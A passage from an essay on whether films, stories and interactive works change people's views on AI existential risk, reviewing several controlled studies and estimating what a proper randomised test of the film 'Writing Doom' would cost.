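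Film may not be the most powerful form, although it has attracted most of the money. *Let's Get Reel* (2026), a study in international relations, compared an AI-generated video with a long text, the same kind of text with pictures, and a short text. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the video did not produce the strongest emotional response. A professional film with good actors might do better. The result is more relevant to cheap AI-made videos, which are becoming a tempting use of small grants.

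Superintelligence also seems remote. *The As-If Machine* (2026) tried to make a different remote danger, cuts to American science funding, feel closer to 1,007 participants. One group used an AI tool to create a story about how the cuts might affect them personally, such as a 14-month wait to see a specialist. A second group read an expert's story about a girl whose cancer was cured, and a third used the same tool to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity. The researchers concluded that personalised stories can make distant policy risks feel close. That favours games and interactive works over films, in which the danger always happens to somebody else. But the finding may not apply to superintelligence, which nobody has encountered, whereas people have waited to see a specialist before.

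### What a proper test would cost

The third group in that experiment is the part most worth copying, because without it nobody could tell whether the story had changed people's views or they had just enjoyed using a new tool. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) used a similar safeguard with AI experts. It randomly assigned them to read a warning by a leading researcher, an older essay on the dangers of technology, a vivid scenario of the near future, or a magazine article about AI that didn't mention existential risk.

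A test of *Writing Doom* could have one group watch the film, a second read its argument as a plain explainer, and a third watch an unrelated comedy of the same length. If half the comedy group agreed that AI might cause human extinction, the researchers would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 60% in one of the other groups. At $7 a person for 35 minutes, that would cost about $8,200. Detecting a rise to 55% would take four times as many people and cost about $33,000. Asking everyone again a month later would cost a little more and show whether the effect had lasted.

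The cheaper version would have cost less than any of the six prizes FLI awarded in 2024.
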